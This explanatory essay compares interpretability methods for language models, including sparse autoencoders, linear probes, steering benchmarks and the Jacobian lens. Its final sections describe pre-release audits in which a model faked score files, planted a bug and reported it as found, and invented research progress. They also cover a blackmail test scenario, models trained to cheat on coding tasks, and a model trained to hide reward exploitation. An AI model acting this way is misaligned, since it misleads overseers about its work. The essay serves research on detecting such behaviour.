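Language models make it harder to check whether a rule has found the right concept. For a runway image, Gopinath and colleagues could confirm that the neurons in their rule responded to pixels on the centre-line. A concept like "the user is joking" has no equivalent place to check, because the evidence may be a contrast between two sentences or something the user wrote a page earlier. Individual words can also mislead. A message that asks how many words a dangerous request contains is harmless, even though it includes the whole request.

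A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each layer it computes a separate activation vector for every token, so a message of 300 tokens gives 300 points in latent space. The engineer has to choose which of them to read. One option is the last token, since the model can use everything before it to compute that vector. Another is to score every token and keep the highest score, which can find a concept anywhere in the text but also lets one false match decide the result. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also used a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. If x_t is the vector for token t, the probe computes

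score = Σ_t w_t (v · x_t), with w_t proportional to exp(q · x_t)

Training sets both q, which determines the weights, and v, which detects the concept.

### Many concepts on few neurons

A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap somewhat. This arrangement, called superposition, works as long as only a few concepts are active at once, and most concepts are irrelevant to any given token.

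Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When two concepts are active, their vectors add.

| Active concepts | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Projection onto B's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
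| B and C | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |

A threshold of 0.25 on the projection identifies B correctly in every row. No box can do this, because the smallest box that contains all three rows with B also contains the row where nothing is active. A box that contains only rows with B, such as "neuron 2 is at least 0.5", misses the row "B and C". The projection fails only if all three concepts are active together, because their vectors then cancel out.

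This makes boxes on single neurons unpromising for language models, unless a concept has its own neuron. Kantamneni and colleagues doubt that the individual numbers in a language model's activation vectors have any special meaning, and a baseline that took the maximum of each number across the tokens worked poorly.

### Sparse autoencoders for language models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rebuild activations from a few active units, can undo superposition if they learn one unit for each direction. In the example, three units could represent the three concepts, although the layer has only two neurons. Researchers collect a language model's activation vectors by running a large body of text through the model. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, includes versions with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million units. These SAEs are trained with a penalty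 on the number of active units instead of the sum of their activations.

In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that this penalty controls only how often units are active on average. Two units that are each active on 10% of tokens receive the same total penalty as one active on 19% and another on 1%. Some units therefore end up active on a large share of tokens, and people often can't interpret them. Adding a penalty on the squared frequencies, which is nearly twice as high for the uneven pair, removed most of these units and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

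Another language model usually names the units. It receives passages that activate a unit to different degrees, along with some that don't activate it, and writes a description of the unit. To test the description, a model uses it to guess how strongly the unit responds to other passages. The description's score is the rank correlation between these guesses and the real activations.

A plain average of these scores can be misleading. Suppose 990 units are each active on one token in 10,000 and score 0.9, while ten units are each active on half of all tokens and score 0.1. The plain average is 0.89, but nearly all the units active on a typical token are among the ten that score 0.1. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each score by how often the unit is active, which gives 0.12 here.

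A unit can detect something well and still have an inaccurate description. Kantamneni and colleagues found a unit that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another unit, described as "mentions of living rooms", reached 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations of such sentences, so it detected an English phrase rather than the concept.

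An engineer can set a threshold on a unit to find a concept, or list the active units to help explain an answer. Changing behaviour with a unit is called steering. The engineer adds a multiple of the unit's direction d to the activation vectors while the model writes:

z → z + αd

A small α may have no visible effect, while a large one makes the model ignore its instructions.

### SAE units against plain probes

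If SAE units match the model's own concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should need less data and be less easily misled than an ordinary linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Most of their experiments used the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 units whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on only those units.

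They then tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five standard methods improves results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and counted only its test score. With plenty of data, they picked the SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain when they cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class rare. When they corrupted up to half of the labels, or changed the style or language of the test texts, plain logistic regression did better on average than the SAE probes.

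An earlier study reported a small advantage for SAE probes that take each unit's maximum over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this advantage, but only against a weak baseline. SAE probes that used the last token beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks, and taking the maximum raised this to 19.6%. When the ordinary probes could also learn how to weight the tokens, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. These percentages would fit one, nine and four wins out of 46 tasks, so the advantage depended on a small number of data sets.

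The Google DeepMind team studied one task, detecting harmful requests, in more depth. They trained probes on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test requests also came with jailbreaks (wording meant to get a model to comply) that were absent from the training data. The harmless examples included tricky ones, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

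A linear probe classified unfamiliar examples almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. A single sparse autoencoder (SAE) unit couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 units could, but it still did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar examples, where Smith and colleagues had expected SAEs to have the advantage. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

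The SAE loses some information, which is part of the problem. When the team trained a linear probe on the vectors rebuilt by the SAE instead of the originals, its AUROC dropped by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The SAE may also split "harmful intent" among its units in a way that no small group of them captures. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and gave fundamental research on them lower priority, but kept them as one tool among others.

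This evidence clearly favours the linear probe when an engineer knows the concept and has labels for it. Both studies used SAEs for mid-sized open models, so better SAEs could change the result. However, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024, and the slight improvement in newer ones was not statistically significant.

### Steering, and why a good detector may steer badly

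*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts and steering with them. The concepts came from the descriptions of Gemma Scope's units, which should have favoured the SAEs. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 examples containing it, and the negative examples were ordinary answers. The detection test also included harder negatives that used a related word in a different sense.

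In the steering test, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores 0. The table shows averages over two layers in each of two models.

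| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE unit chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE unit chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
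| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The weak detection score for SAEs seems to come mostly from choosing units by their names. Using labelled examples to choose the unit closes about nine tenths of the gap to the best method. But a classifier that uses only word counts, and nothing from inside the language model, does as well as the unit chosen this way. Many of the concepts must therefore have been easy to recognise from vocabulary, unlike a concept such as "the user is joking".

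Choosing the units better did not improve steering. The linear probe is an even clearer example, with nearly the best detection score and the worst steering score in the table. As in the experiments on drawings of trains, accurate detection of a concept does not reliably predict its effect on the output.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underestimated SAEs. They report steering scores close to those of LoRA when a supervised procedure selects and labels the units. This weakens the claim that SAE directions are unsuitable for steering, but the supervision gives up part of the appeal of a method that needs no labels. LoRA was also well behind prompting in the original comparison, so prompting, the simplest method, is probably the best one to try first if an engineer only wants a model to mention a concept.

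### Concepts that nobody listed

Defenders of SAEs reply that these experiments test SAEs on the wrong task. *Position* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be less effective when the concept is known in advance, but argues that their strength is discovering unknown concepts. For example, auditors could use them to look for unknown influences that bias a model's output, and medical researchers could use them to look for unknown predictors of disease.

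The Google DeepMind team found a spurious correlation in its own data. One of the SAE units that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. All the harmful requests were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. The team corrected this and other differences in format before running its comparison. The SAE therefore contributed to the linear probe's excellent result, and the team isn't sure it would have noticed the flaw without it.

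Kantamneni and colleagues checked whether a simpler method could lead to the same kind of discovery. In a data set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, an SAE unit for full stops distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text. It also responded most strongly to punctuation, so it would have led them to the same flaw in the data set.

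In a second case, a unit that responded to ungrammatical text disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Three language models, deciding by majority vote, rejected 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. An ordinary probe also flagged the mislabelled sentences. But after training on the faulty labels, the single unit was considerably more accurate than the probe on those sentences, perhaps because one unit has little capacity to learn the errors.

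Simpler methods could match the SAE's discoveries in the cases where someone tried. But when a data set has several flaws, an ordinary probe blends them into one direction, while an SAE can list flaws such as question marks and brackets as separate units. Looking up existing descriptions of those units is also quicker than running a probe over millions of tokens. It makes sense to use an SAE to search for surprises and a probe to measure whatever turns up, although the evidence for this comes from examples rather than a benchmark.

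### Reading the words a model is disposed to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) avoids the naming problem with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which gives every token in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer. Moving an activation vector along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later in the text.

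To find the directions, the researchers measure how a small change in the vector h at layer ℓ affects the final layer's vector, at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation vector by the matrix J_ℓ and then applying the model's output step gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are the readout. Nobody has to label examples, train an SAE or describe its units, but the lens can identify only concepts that have a single-token name. The older logit lens leaves out J_ℓ and is less reliable in earlier layers.

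The study's main results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. When the model is given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout at intermediate layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the vector's components along "spider" and "ant" and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, a swap produced the intended new answer 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

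Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which is good evidence that the model used the animal to work out the number. If swapping the animals worked only because the direction for "spider" contains some "8", both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

A word can also appear in the readout without affecting the output. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in four tasks. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author in that language. The swap had no effect when the model had to continue the passage, which it still did in fluent Spanish. The experiment covered only eight passages, but the contrast between tasks was nearly complete. Whether a language model uses a concept therefore depends on the task, so an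 engineer can't settle the question once for all tasks.

### Tracing a wrong answer

An attribution graph is one way to trace how a language model produced an answer. Its nodes are active units, and its arrows estimate how much each unit contributed to later units and to the output. Interventions are needed to confirm these estimates. The circuits in the 2025 study of vision transformers had much the same form.

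The J-lens gives a rougher trace without the arrows. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the readouts of Opus 4.5 showed 21 first, then 42 in later layers and 49 near the end. Separate interventions confirmed this order. If a model gave a wrong total, the first wrong intermediate value would suggest where the calculation failed. If it answered "6" to the question about webs, a readout of "ant" would suggest that it had picked the wrong animal, while "spider" would suggest that it had the wrong number of legs for the right animal.

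The swap experiments made correct answers wrong, so these uses for debugging are only suggestions. For questions like these, an engineer could also ask for the animal and its number of legs separately, or have the model write out each step. An internal trace is more useful when the written steps may not match the model's calculation, or when the model answers each part correctly on its own but fails on the combination.

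### Audits before release

Developers also use concept readings to check models for unwanted behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues describe four cases from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the readout while it typed the false values. In another, after failing to find a bug in some software, the model decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything about deception.

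A person who compared the files before and after would have caught the edited scores without the lens. A readout still helps people choose which of thousands of transcripts to inspect, and it may help distinguish deliberate falsification from a mistake. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often "fake" appears when nothing is wrong.

The model's behaviour alone was harder to interpret in a case from the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's document describing the model and its safety tests. An auditor gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress. The readout on the search results contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had classed the results as an attempt to manipulate it. Asking the model why it ignored them would be simpler,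 but its answer might be as unreliable as its first report.

Researchers can also use concepts to check whether a safety test measures what it is supposed to. In one scenario, an assistant with access to company email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them its written reasoning mentioned that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and similar words, mentions of a test fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs.

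Reading the model's reasoning would have been enough to discover that it suspected a test, but not to learn how it behaves without that suspicion. A more realistic scenario might have shown this, although it is hard to write one that a model never suspects. The result would be stronger with a control that removed the same number of unrelated directions. The researchers had also chosen the words from readouts on the same six versions of the scenario.

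### Finding the training behind a behaviour

When a model misbehaves, its developers want to know which training data caused the behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues compared four versions of a model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks. The first had ordinary training, and each later version added a stage: training on invented documents about ways to cheat, then programming practice with rewards, then safety training.

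On 40 ordinary programming requests, words such as "trick" and "secretly" were almost absent from the first version's readouts but already common in the second's, before the model had received any reward for cheating. They became more common after the practice and less common after the safety training. The comparison therefore points to the documents as the origin but doesn't identify the passages responsible, so a developer would still have to search the data from that stage. Searching for descriptions of cheating would have found these documents directly, and programming tests would have revealed the cheating, since the model cheated on a large fraction of tasks.

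A second experiment used a model trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even for questions such as 17 times 23, but never in a normal model's. Neither word appeared with the logit lens. However, the researchers knew what to look for. An auditor who didn't might have overlooked the two words, because they appeared among ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant".

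Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that such monitoring is sufficient. Some readouts make no sense to people, and a plan may not show up clearly if its central idea has no single-token name. A behaviour that training has made automatic might also occur without the related words appearing in the readout, much as the model could continue a Spanish passage after the researchers had replaced "Spanish" with "French".
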